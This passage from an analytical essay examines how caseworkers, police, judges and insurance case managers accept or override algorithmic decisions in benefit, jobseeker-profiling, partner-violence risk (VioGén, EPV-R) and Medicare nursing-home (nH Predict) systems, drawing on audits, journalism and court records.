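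The caseworker was one of the safeguards. In the researchers' scenario, a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant who is entitled to a benefit. Avola applies the rules correctly to that information and recommends a refusal. The caseworker sees Avola as software that simply implements the law and is therefore free of the biases that affect systems trained on data, so they sign the refusal without checking the facts.

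The researchers add that managers may encourage this belief in the tool's neutrality. The legal adviser from one of the civil society organisations suggested that caseworkers might also be short of time, and might have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing for quality-assurance staff to check. If so, caseworkers would have little real say in the final decision.

Researchers drew up this scenario and did not observe it in practice. De Troya and colleagues did not watch caseworkers use Avola, none of the eight participants was a caseworker, and the adviser qualified the remark about justifications with "perhaps". The study describes a way the safeguard could fail but does not estimate how often it does.

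The researchers did find circumstances that would make such a failure hard to notice. The city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights included a question about which error metrics were used. The answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. When an applicant complains, the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may well be the person who accepted Avola's result. If each complaint stays with its caseworker, nobody may notice that many of them have the same cause. Still, de Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment, and the error rate could be low even though no figure was given.

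If the city does require a written justification, that is not necessarily bad. A caseworker who departs from a correctly coded rule on correct facts is departing from the law, and an applicant refused in this way would want somebody to ask why. The requirement becomes a problem when it covers only departures, because a caseworker can then accept a refusal based on an out-of-date address without having to explain it.

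### What it cost to change the result

In Austria, an adviser who wanted to correct the score could read an explanation, consult a colleague and draw on an interview, which made overriding easier. The tracking of changes made it riskier to accept every score, because the adviser might have to answer for doing so.

Polish clerks and Austrian advisers were both formally allowed to change the algorithm's result, but Austrian jobseekers had more ways to object to it. They could use the interview, the support agreement or the ombudsman in each office, and an objection gives even a hurried adviser a reason to look again. Polish claimants could not see the reasoning or demand a second look, so the clerk had to notice the problem, find the time and take responsibility for the change without any prompting. The strictness of managers therefore explains only part of the difference between the two countries.

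Under the Austrian design, advisers who know that a low rate of changes will attract attention can alter a few borderline cases for show. They would then look independent on paper, though their decisions in the cases that mattered might be no better than before.

### Do rare changes show pressure or agreement?

A defender of the Polish scheme could reply that clerks rarely changed profiles because the profiles were usually right. At 0.58%, this is hard to believe. If two clerks sorted people at random in the national proportions, they would agree

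0.02² + 0.65² + 0.33² ≈ 53%

of the time. Experienced clerks who actually listened to people would agree much more often than that. But they would have to reach the same result as the software for 994 people in every 1,000, and judgements about how ready someone is for work are surely not that uniform.

The figure also limits how many errors the clerks can have caught. If the system misplaced one person in ten, clerks corrected at most 5.8% of the errors, even if every change they made was right. For them to have caught half the errors, the system would have had to misplace no more than about 1.2% of people. An interview with fixed answers could conceivably be that accurate, but it would be very surprising. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that restricted access to such algorithms makes it hard to assess their credibility.

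So independent agreement probably can't explain the Polish figure of 0.58%, but that doesn't mean clerks were afraid. A clerk with a queue outside the door may never form an opinion about the profile. Another may think the profile is a little harsh but within reason, and let it stand. Only a clerk who believes the profile is wrong and keeps quiet is under pressure in the ordinary sense. All three look the same in the statistics. Of the usual explanations, lack of time fits the first clerk, fear of superiors fits the third, and belief in the system's objectivity could make any of them less inclined to check the profile.

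An employment service could use ordinary records to separate these possibilities. If time was the problem, clerks should change more profiles in quiet weeks than in busy ones. If superiors were the problem, the rate of changes should shift when a new manager arrives, even if the clients stay much the same. An office could also ask clerks to choose profiles for a sample of people before seeing the software's choices. If the two differed in, say, 15% of the sample while colleagues elsewhere changed only 0.58% of profiles, the software's result would be affecting the decision. The office would still have to find out whether the clerks or the software were right more often.

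Rare changes would mean much less in the Dutch city. If a rule engine has correct rules and correct facts, caseworkers should accept its result nearly every time, except where the law leaves room for discretion. A caseworker who never overrode Avola might be doing the job perfectly. The city would learn more by checking the records behind a sample of refused applications with the applicants, because the researchers' scenario would show up there.

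## Partner-violence risk scores used by police and judges in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and software called VioGén uses the answers to score the risk that the man will attack her again. The score largely determines how much police protection she gets. The officer can raise the score but not lower it, whereas Polish clerks and Austrian advisers could change their software's result in either direction. The score then goes to a court, where a judge who took no part in the questionnaire may use it for a different decision.

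Spain's interior ministry launched the VioGén system in 2007 under a 2004 law on gender violence, and introduced it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives a detailed outside account. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, but that audit never took place. Eticas therefore had no access to the system's data and relied on the developers' publications, court statistics and interviews with 31 women.

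### From the questionnaire to the protection

The form that police began using in March 2019 lists 35 risk indicators. They include the use of weapons, jealousy, an escalation of threats in the past six months, suicidal behaviour by the man, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. The officer marks each one as present or absent after questioning the woman, and can also consult witnesses, documents and police databases. The software then adds up the weights of the indicators that are present:

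score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₅*x*₃₅

Each *x* is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if it is absent, and each *w* is that indicator's weight. Indicators more strongly linked to repeat violence in past cases have larger weights. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, declined to disclose the exact formula.

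The total score falls into one of five levels. Eticas gives the thresholds for version 4.0, which preceded the 2019 form, and the distribution of active cases in 2021. The reassessment intervals come from *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (San Martín Segura, 2023), a legal study of the police protocols.

| Level | Score (version 4.0) | Longest wait before reassessment | Share of active cases, 2021 |
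|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.4 | 90 days | 45.30% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 60 days | 41.82% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 30 days | 12.02% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 7 days | 0.83% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 72 hours | 0.02% |

Suppose an officer ticks three indicators with weights of 5, 8 and 9 (invented numbers), giving a score of 22 and a medium risk level. If the woman is too frightened to mention what the third indicator covers, the score drops to 13 and the level to low.

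At the lower levels, a woman mostly gets follow-up calls or an occasional discreet check. Higher levels can bring patrols near her home, access to a shelter and tracking of the man's movements. At the extreme level, police protect her around the clock.

When the developers set the thresholds, they wanted few dangerous cases to end up at the bottom, most serious cases to score above medium, and the size of each group to suit the available resources. Eticas concludes that the system gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford. This goes a little beyond the evidence, which doesn't show that the thresholds change whenever the budget does. But the developers had already decided roughly how many women would get patrols before any officer met a claimant.

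The March 2019 revision added a second calculation, the H-scale, to estimate the risk that the man will kill the woman. A high result can automatically raise the woman's risk level, so the software began making some of the upward corrections that had previously depended on an officer. It can also flag the case to judges and prosecutors as one "of special relevance". The revision also introduced categories for children at risk and a personal safety plan for each woman. According to López Ossorio, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled with the change.

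### An override in one direction

Under the 2019 protocol, an officer who thinks the computed level is too low can raise it, but nobody at the police station can lower it by hand. Eticas and San Martín Segura agree on this. The level can fall later if a reassessment produces a lower score.

Barring officers from lowering the computed risk level is a sensible precaution against those who do not believe women. One woman told Eticas that an officer had called her a liar. She waited at the station until the next shift so that she could report to someone else, and the whole visit took twelve hours. The first officer could not have lowered her computed level under the rule, but he could have left boxes unticked. The software would then have produced a low level, and he would have appeared to agree with it.

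An officer can also leave boxes unticked in good faith, because the victim has not told them everything. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reports the case of Luz, a woman from a southern village who said she had repeatedly received low scores because she was ashamed and afraid to tell the whole story to police officers, some of whom she knew. Her risk level rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer. In such a case, the officer may be free to raise the score but have no information that would justify it.

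### The origin of the 95% figure

Eticas takes the 95% agreement rate for VioGén from Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis, completed in Madrid. San Martín Segura notes that the thesis's empirical study of the protocols ends in December 2013, so the figure is nearly thirteen years old at best and predates both version 4.0 and the H-scale.

In 2024 officials told The New York Times that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. The newspaper gives no period or count for this, so the officials may have measured the rate again or repeated the old number. Eticas also cites a 2020 article in which Estévez Mendoza writes that officers relied more on the computed result when the pandemic increased their workload. Eticas has no data on how this affected women's protection.

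In one passage Eticas writes that 95% of officers, rather than 95% of cases, leave the score unchanged. That would mean a few sceptics make all the changes, whereas if the figure refers to cases, every officer might be raising one score in twenty.

Agreement alone shows little about whether people are using their judgement, and the one-way rule makes this rate even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a medium risk level should be low cannot record that view, so the case counts as agreement. If the rule already applied in the years the thesis covers, the true rate of disagreement could be well above 5%.

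Even if police raised the VioGén risk level in only 5% of assessments, that would be almost nine times the rate at which Polish clerks changed profiles. Police carried out more than 3 million assessments between 2007 and 2019, so at that rate they would have raised the level about 150,000 times. If they did intervene that often, Eticas's description of VioGén as an automated system in practice, with minimal human oversight, seems too strong. But officers may have raised the level in the wrong cases, and nobody has published a correction rate.

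Eticas infers from the 95% figure that officers are delegating their judgement to the system, but it interviewed women, lawyers and campaigners, not officers. Lack of time and training would explain the figure at least as well. When Eticas wrote, about 27,000 officers helped monitor VioGén cases, and only 2,000 of them specialised in gender violence. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

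Eticas recommends that officers justify the risk level in writing whether they raise it or leave it unchanged. This would remove the extra paperwork for overriding that may discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with Avola, but officers who are already overloaded would have to write a report on every case.

### Further violence against women with low scores

According to interior ministry figures published by The New York Times, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported further harm. These figures count only reported attacks, and in a 2019 national survey only 21.7% of women who had suffered partner violence had reported the man. Women who have already gone to the police may be more willing to go again, but the true rates are probably still higher.

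The figures still suggest that the score separates safer cases from more dangerous ones. The ministry says repeat attacks occur in about 15% of all cases, and 83% of active cases are at the two lowest levels. If the repeat rate in those lower-level cases is between 8% and 14%, the rate in the other 17% must be between about 20% and 49%. This estimate assumes the ministry counted repeat attacks the same way each time, which is uncertain. The gap might be wider without the extra protection that women at the higher levels receive.

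A woman rated low risk still has about a one in seven chance of reporting another attack. The earlier formula for when to override can be applied to the consequences for everyone rather than for the officer. Raising her level is then worthwhile if the protection works and if leaving a woman unprotected before another attack is more than about six times as bad as protecting a woman who turns out not to need it. Many people would say that it is, but the same reasoning applies to every woman rated low risk. In 2021 there were about 29,000 active cases at that level and 8,350 at medium, so raising them all would have more than quadrupled the medium group. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander in Seville, where about 20 new cases arrive every day, told The New York Times that police could not possibly protect every victim. An officer's freedom to raise a level therefore depends in practice partly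 on how many patrols are available.

### Why a sample of killings cannot give the error rate

The New York Times also examined reports that a Spanish judicial agency released almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the VioGén risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these women, 55 had been classified as negligible or low risk.

Of the killed women in the sample, 56% had a low or negligible VioGén score. The error rate for those scores is a different figure, the share of all women with such scores who came to harm. By the ministry's count, partners or former partners killed 247 women after a VioGén assessment, out of about 814,000 reported victims, or 0.03%. The ministry would not disclose the scores of the 247. If 56% of them were at the two lowest levels, as in the sample, and 83% of all reported victims were, then about 1 in 4,900 women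 at those levels were killed, compared with about 1 in 1,300 at the higher levels. If VioGén had assigned levels at random, about 83% of the killed women would have been at the two lowest levels, rather than 56%.

The sample of killings also leaves out women who survived because a high score brought them protection. Ángeles Carmona, who presided over the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville who had to wear a tracking wristband because of his high score. Police saw the signal moving quickly towards the woman's home and broke in as he was trying to suffocate her with a pillow. Suppose that ten men would kill their partners if the police did nothing, and that VioGén rates the risk as high for six of the women and low for four. If protection saves four of the six, then six women die, four of whom had low scores. A reporter who looked only at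 the deaths would conclude that VioGén had missed 67% of the cases, although it had missed four of the original ten, or 40%.

The ministry also objects to using this sample because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner from the one the police had assessed.

None of this proves that the scores are good at identifying women in danger of being killed. AlgorithmWatch reports that, according to a leaked judicial document from 2014, 14 of the 15 women (93%) killed that year after reporting a man had been classed as at low or unspecified risk. In 2015, the first year in Eticas' table, 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, so assigning levels at random in the same proportions would have done about as well. Fifteen deaths are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily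 on the more favorable calculation.

Eticas did its own count from court records and found that of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting a man, 71 had no protection order. Eticas calls these false negatives, but judges grant protection orders, so the count reflects decisions by both the police and the courts. Its finding that VioGén gave systematically lower scores to women without children has the same problem, because the records contain no scores. They show that 6 of 21 women without children had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 women with children, and the first group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

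### The score in the courtroom

The police send their assessment to the prosecutor, and it enters the court file. San Martín Segura points out that the ministry did not design it for judges. The first form is meant to be a sensitive screening test that misses few dangerous men but raises false alarms, and the ministry has advised caution about using it in judicial decisions. A judge who knew this might still wrongly find a low score more reassuring, because the test is supposed to err on the side of alarm.

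Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day, with a swollen black eye, she asked a court for a restraining order. As The New York Times reports, the judge refused, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

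In a 2018 case in Castellón, a woman reported her husband's threats, and the police rated her risk as low. She asked a judge to stop him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of the low rating, and seven months later the father killed both girls. The score estimated the risk of renewed violence against the mother, but the judge had to decide whether the children would be safe with their father. Even an accurate score could therefore have misled the court about the children's safety.

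A low score can also limit what a court order achieves. Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. She was tired during the police interview and wanted to go home, and VioGén scored her risk as low. A judge granted a restraining order, but family and friends say her husband largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after she went to the police.

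The one-way rule protects a woman only when the police make the decision, because a judge can treat the computed risk level as a reason to refuse a protection order she would otherwise have received.

A judge's review of the police risk score adds a second check only if the judge forms a separate view. Suppose an officer and a judge would each catch 30% of wrongly low scores. Working independently, they would catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% between them. If the judge adopts the level the police chose, the total stays at 30%. The officer may even try less hard, believing that a judge will examine the case properly, while the judge assumes that the police already have.

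The judge may also count the same evidence twice. The score is calculated largely from the woman's statement to the police, so if she was frightened and said little, both the statement and the score will make the danger look small. Judges can ask for a separate forensic assessment, but since 2020 the recommended form for it has been an adaptation of the police questionnaire, so the assessment may have the same faults as the score. Forensic staff can still use another method.

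### The Basque Country's EPV-R

The Basque police, the Ertzaintza, use a different questionnaire, the EPV-R, whose Spanish name means roughly "scale for predicting the risk of serious partner violence, revised". According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, its result goes to the judge in every case of partner violence. The 20 items fall into five groups: personal data, the state of the relationship, the type of violence, the man's profile and the woman's vulnerability. The items include threats with weapons, "very intense jealousy" and the woman's belief that the man may kill her.

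In the original EPV, each item was worth one point, and a score of 10 or more meant high risk. A 2010 revision gave the more predictive items up to three points each, for a maximum score of 48. Scores above 24 now indicate severe risk, those above 18 high risk, and those of about 10 or more medium risk. Officers must ask at least 12 of the questions, including six of the more predictive ones.

Several items depend heavily on the officer's judgment. The first is whether the man or the woman is an immigrant. The user guide defines this as coming from a foreign country, but Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector who developed the police platform, told AlgorithmWatch that it means having a non-Western culture. A man from France would get the point under the guide but not under Fernandez's reading. The officer also decides how jealous a man has to be to get three points.

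Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022), in *Judging the algorithm*, re-examined the published results for the original version. Its developers had tested it on 1,081 men whose partners had reported them in 2005 and 2006. The violence was severe in 269 cases and less severe in 812. With the cut-off at 10 points, the results were:

| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe violence | 129 | 140 |
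| Less severe violence | 151 | 661 |

The EPV missed 140 of the 269 severe cases, or 52%. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, lower than the 75.1% that would have come from calling every case "less severe". At a cut-off of 6, the tool would have caught about 224 severe cases, 95 more than at the original cut-off, and raised about 293 more false alarms. The developers had called their original cut-off a reasonable balance, but Valdivia and colleagues would accept more false alarms because a missed severe case can lead to a death.

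The 52% is limited evidence about the scores judges see today. It concerns the original EPV, and the developers did not publish equivalent results for the revision. It also measures how well the score distinguished severe from less severe violence that had already happened, so it is not a rate of failed predictions. A score below 10 did not necessarily mean low risk, since 5 to 9 points counted as moderate.

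Their account of the courtroom relies on one judge's experience. They write that Basque judges have received the scores since 2010 without sufficient training or a detailed description of the 20 items. Judges see the result without a breakdown, a warning about its reliability or the number of unanswered questions. The revised method fills in missing answers with averages. "I don't know what is behind this assessment", the judge told them. Defence lawyers can cite a low result to argue against protective measures.

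The word "low" may mislead a court. The developers built the scale using data on men already reported for violence, so "low risk" means low compared with other reported men. A judge who doesn't know this could easily take a low-risk man to be almost harmless.

Judges sometimes disagree with the score. In 2018 a woman whom the researchers call M reported that her ex-husband was hanging around her home and ringing the entryphone. He had previous complaints against him and had been under a restraining order. The EPV-R rated the risk as low, apparently because its items concentrate on weapons and physical violence. The judge assessed it as high and moved to impose another restraining order. This judge had the authority to decide alone and could consider the man's history directly. But according to García Marcos, who was an examining judge in the Basque Country for 14 years, judges on duty sometimes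 have to decide within an hour when the evidence is unclear. They are probably most tempted to rely on the score in those cases.

Basque officers, like those who use VioGén, can raise the result but not lower it. Fernandez told AlgorithmWatch that they normally raise it, but the force keeps no record of how often. If he is right, the judge may be looking at an officer's opinion without knowing it. He also said that no woman under the force's protection had been killed since 2011. Twenty women died in partner killings in the region between then and 2020, and the public statistics do not show whether the police were protecting any of them.

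### The case for the scores

López Ossorio and his colleagues have published several validation studies of VioGén. For version 4.0, they took women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015 and followed them until the end of April 2016. They used 60% of the 3,907 cases to build the model and 40% to test it. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by his team with AUC values between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman whose partner attacks again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman whose partner doesn't. Random scores would give 0.5, so VioGén does better than chance. Eticas objects that the people who developed the system also did most of the research on it, and the ministry has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

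The H-scale has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 60%, so it flags 84% of the cases that end in a killing and 40% of those that don't. The developers report that 19% of flagged cases were killings, which is only possible if killings made up about a tenth of their sample. Among women who report violence, the actual rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the H-scale would flag about 4,000 of every 10,000 women to identify two or three killings. The ministry's argument that killings are too rare to predict accurately is therefore strong, but it applies to the H-scale too.

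The ministry's main claim for VioGén is that it has helped to reduce violence, which the ministry calls an "incontestable fact". Repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. But VioGén also brought periodic follow-up, shared records and police protection, and any of these could have helped even if the risk score had been useless. Two assessments by Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has studied the system, could well both be right. He told AlgorithmWatch in 2020 that it was among the best things available, and The New York Times in 2024 that its effectiveness remained unclear.

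Before VioGén, officers relied on their own judgement. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, says that investigations depended on the experience of whichever policeman was handling the case. A young officer on a night shift might have had very little experience, but can now at least work through a list of what matters. To find out how much the score adds, researchers would need to compare such officers with and without it, but for legal and ethical reasons the police cannot leave a random group of women without an assessment.

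## naviHealth: staff held to an algorithm's prediction by performance targets

naviHealth, an American company that manages rehabilitation care for health insurers, measured how much longer patients stayed in nursing homes than the software predicted, and gave its case managers a limit on the difference. Austria's employment service, by contrast, planned to watch for advisers who accepted the computed score too readily.

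The insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays them a fixed amount per member, so they save money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner. They must still cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, which can include up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

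Shorter stays can be good for patients. Most would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. Nursing homes used to earn more by keeping patients longer, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care.

### From a patient's file to a payment denial

Ross and Herman (2023) give the fullest account of naviHealth's software, nH Predict, in their articles for the health news outlet STAT, which the Pulitzer Prize site collects under the title *Finalist*. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of about six million and uses their records to estimate how long this patient will stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it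 predicted 17 days.

Past stays show how long people remained in a nursing home, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some patients leave because they can't pay or their insurance is poor, and that the algorithm learns from those departures too. naviHealth has published no study of the tool's accuracy, and comparing predicted with actual stays could mislead. If the tool predicts a 17-day stay and the patient goes home on day 17 because the insurer stops paying, the prediction will look perfect regardless of how the patient fares afterwards.

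Under Medicare's rules, a patient qualifies for coverage by needing skilled care, even if the care only keeps their condition from getting worse. The algorithm may be right that similar patients left after 17 days, but a particular patient may still need skilled care then.

The case manager gathers the medical records, runs the algorithm, and then either presses for more days or recommends that payment stop. One of naviHealth's physicians makes the final decision, but works from a file that the case manager has put together. If the case manager never asks for an extension, the physician has no disagreement between the case manager and the algorithm to settle. If the physician denies further coverage, the patient can leave, pay for the rest of the stay or appeal.

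Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, went through this process in 2019. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. Her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or reach the bathroom without help. According to records STAT obtained, two days before the denial a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

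Her case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, so the new owner can't have introduced the practice of citing the prediction. Former employees say they had less freedom to disagree with it after 2020.

### The 3% and 1% targets

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the case manager was expected to keep their combined stays under 101 days.

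One case manager had 27 patients when STAT visited. If each had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days across all of them. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, told the Senate about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past the predicted stay of 13.2 days. Letting that patient finish the treatment would have used up the whole allowance, even at 3%.

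Long and short stays often don't cancel out over a few hundred patients, so an aggregate target is less fair than it sounds. Suppose the predictions are right on average, and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). A case manager with 300 such patients a year, who neither hurried nor delayed anyone, would miss a 3% target by chance in about 13% of years, and a 1% target in about 36%.

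The change from 3% to 1% may have been less drastic than it looks, because the 2023 document included "short stays" in the calculation and the 2022 document did not mention them. These were stays in which patients quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient predicted to stay 17 days who leaves after three frees up 14 days for the case manager's other patients. This means that a patient who relapses and goes back to hospital improves the case manager's figures. In a presentation STAT saw, the case managers met the target early in 2023 and drifted above it in the summer.

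The target also changes the arithmetic of overriding. In the benefit office, an official paid the penalty *O* only for a mistaken override. Here the extra days count against the case manager even if the patient needed them, so an extension costs *O* in every case. Following the prediction still costs *pF*, the chance that it is wrong times the penalty for a mistaken acceptance. Seeking an extension is the safer course only if

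*p* > *O* / *F*.

If *O* is larger than *F*, the required probability would exceed 1, so even a case manager who was certain that a patient should stay would do better, personally, to recommend the denial.

*F* was not zero at naviHealth. The company tracked appeals by case manager, and an appeal typically added several days to a stay, which in principle could have discouraged premature denials. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, recalls a supervisor telling her that her appeals were high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. She got the impression that managers thought she should have explained the prediction to patients better.

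### What the employees and the company say

The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence on how managers enforced it comes mostly from former employees. Ross and Herman interviewed five for one article and three for another, and nearly all spoke anonymously. The employees said that supervisors scrutinized them when a patient stayed past the predicted date, that there was talk of retraining those who repeatedly sought exceptions, and that dismissal was possible. Several thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how the company applied it.

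Lynch, the one who gave her name, says naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals. These included the length-of-stay target, but she had also missed deadlines for paperwork, so her dismissal doesn't show whether missing the target alone would have got someone fired. She also recalls a 78-year-old man who couldn't yet climb his stairs after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch found this humiliating to ask, but Medicare's rules didn't seem to her to support a longer stay.

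In internal messages from 2021, employees complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients whom the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare treats as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that was true, some case managers had used their freedom to disagree, but the physician who made the final decision hadn't noticed.

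naviHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and "is not used to make coverage determinations". Medical directors make every adverse decision, it says, and they apply Medicare's criteria. The company told STAT that its physicians are trained to read the whole file, and that it was unaware of the complaints about antibiotics. It described the 1% target as one of several measures, based on company-wide data, which supervisors did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

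Much of this reply is consistent with the documents. A physician can sign every denial while a target for case managers affects which patients the physician hears about and when. The reply is harder to reconcile with the medical director who cited 16.6 days in Walter's case, or with a 2023 document that listed the target among an individual case manager's goals.

naviHealth's own data could show how much the prediction influenced the date on which payment stopped. If physicians judged each patient's recovery independently, the denials should be spread over many days around the predicted date, whereas a cluster on the date itself would suggest that the date was driving them. Walter's denial came on the day. Another patient in the articles, Gary Bent, first received a discharge date of 4 July 2022, but the denials didn't begin until 23 July. A handful of cases that reached reporters, often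 through lawyers, can't settle which pattern is typical.

### What federal investigators found

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by its majority staff, draws on more than 280,000 pages from three large insurers. It mostly concerns *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval before a patient is admitted, which is an earlier decision than when to end a stay. These are the shares of requests for nursing-home rehabilitation (skilled nursing facilities, in Medicare's terms) that each insurer initially denied:

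| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, went from about 3,000 denials in 2019 to about 34,000 in 2022, its first full year with naviHealth managing these requests. But Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate fell slightly over the same period. The rise at UnitedHealthcare may have had more to do with what that insurer wanted from naviHealth than with the software.

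A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 describes a care coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital "to determine optimal" placement. The insurer told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it meant the tool decided admissions. But Ross and Herman cite one current and one former employee who said staff had used the algorithm to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

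*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for nursing-home rehabilitation that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

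HHS OIG concludes that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and questions whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. Its summary doesn't blame an algorithm. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* treats the reversals as evidence that the contractors' "algorithm or AI tools" get decisions wrong, but the figures can't show this because they combine decisions made with and without such tools.

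The head of Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, objects that the findings are based on 2024 data and that plans have since dropped more than 15% of their prior authorisations (MedCity News, 2026). AHIP, the insurers' association, says the inspector general ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of nursing homes. Neither objection explains why insurers reversed nearly every denial that somebody challenged.

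Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts UnitedHealth's own reversal rate at 99.7%. The first reviewers may have been careless, appeals may have supplied missing documents, or insurers may have conceded because so few people appeal that reversals cost little. Insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed denials for other kinds of care. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives rates of 36% for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Yet naviHealth had denied 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 14% for nursing homes.

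The inspector general also found that insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Until November 2023, according to documents STAT obtained, naviHealth's frontline reviewers could not approve most such requests and had to pass them to a physician. Employees said the physicians usually refused. naviHealth disputed that and said the cases were complex. After it lifted the restriction, one employee said, managers asked staff to log their approvals of these patients in a spreadsheet. A spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction. If managers did give it, staff were formally free to approve these requests but were monitored when they did.

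### The lawsuit

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. The court has not ruled on the allegation in the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*.

The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims that the companies broke the terms of their own plan documents survived, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Those documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case depends partly on what it means for a physician to make one.

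UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physician medical directors for the eight named plaintiffs. A company might answer that largely by producing eight physicians' signatures, and evidence about targets, training and discipline would have had to wait. The judge refused in September 2025, mainly because two stages would cause delay and duplicate work (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

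The plaintiffs also want to represent other plan members, but the court has not yet decided whether they may. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for their expert evidence on that question to September 2026. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence against their claim that members overpaid for their insurance.

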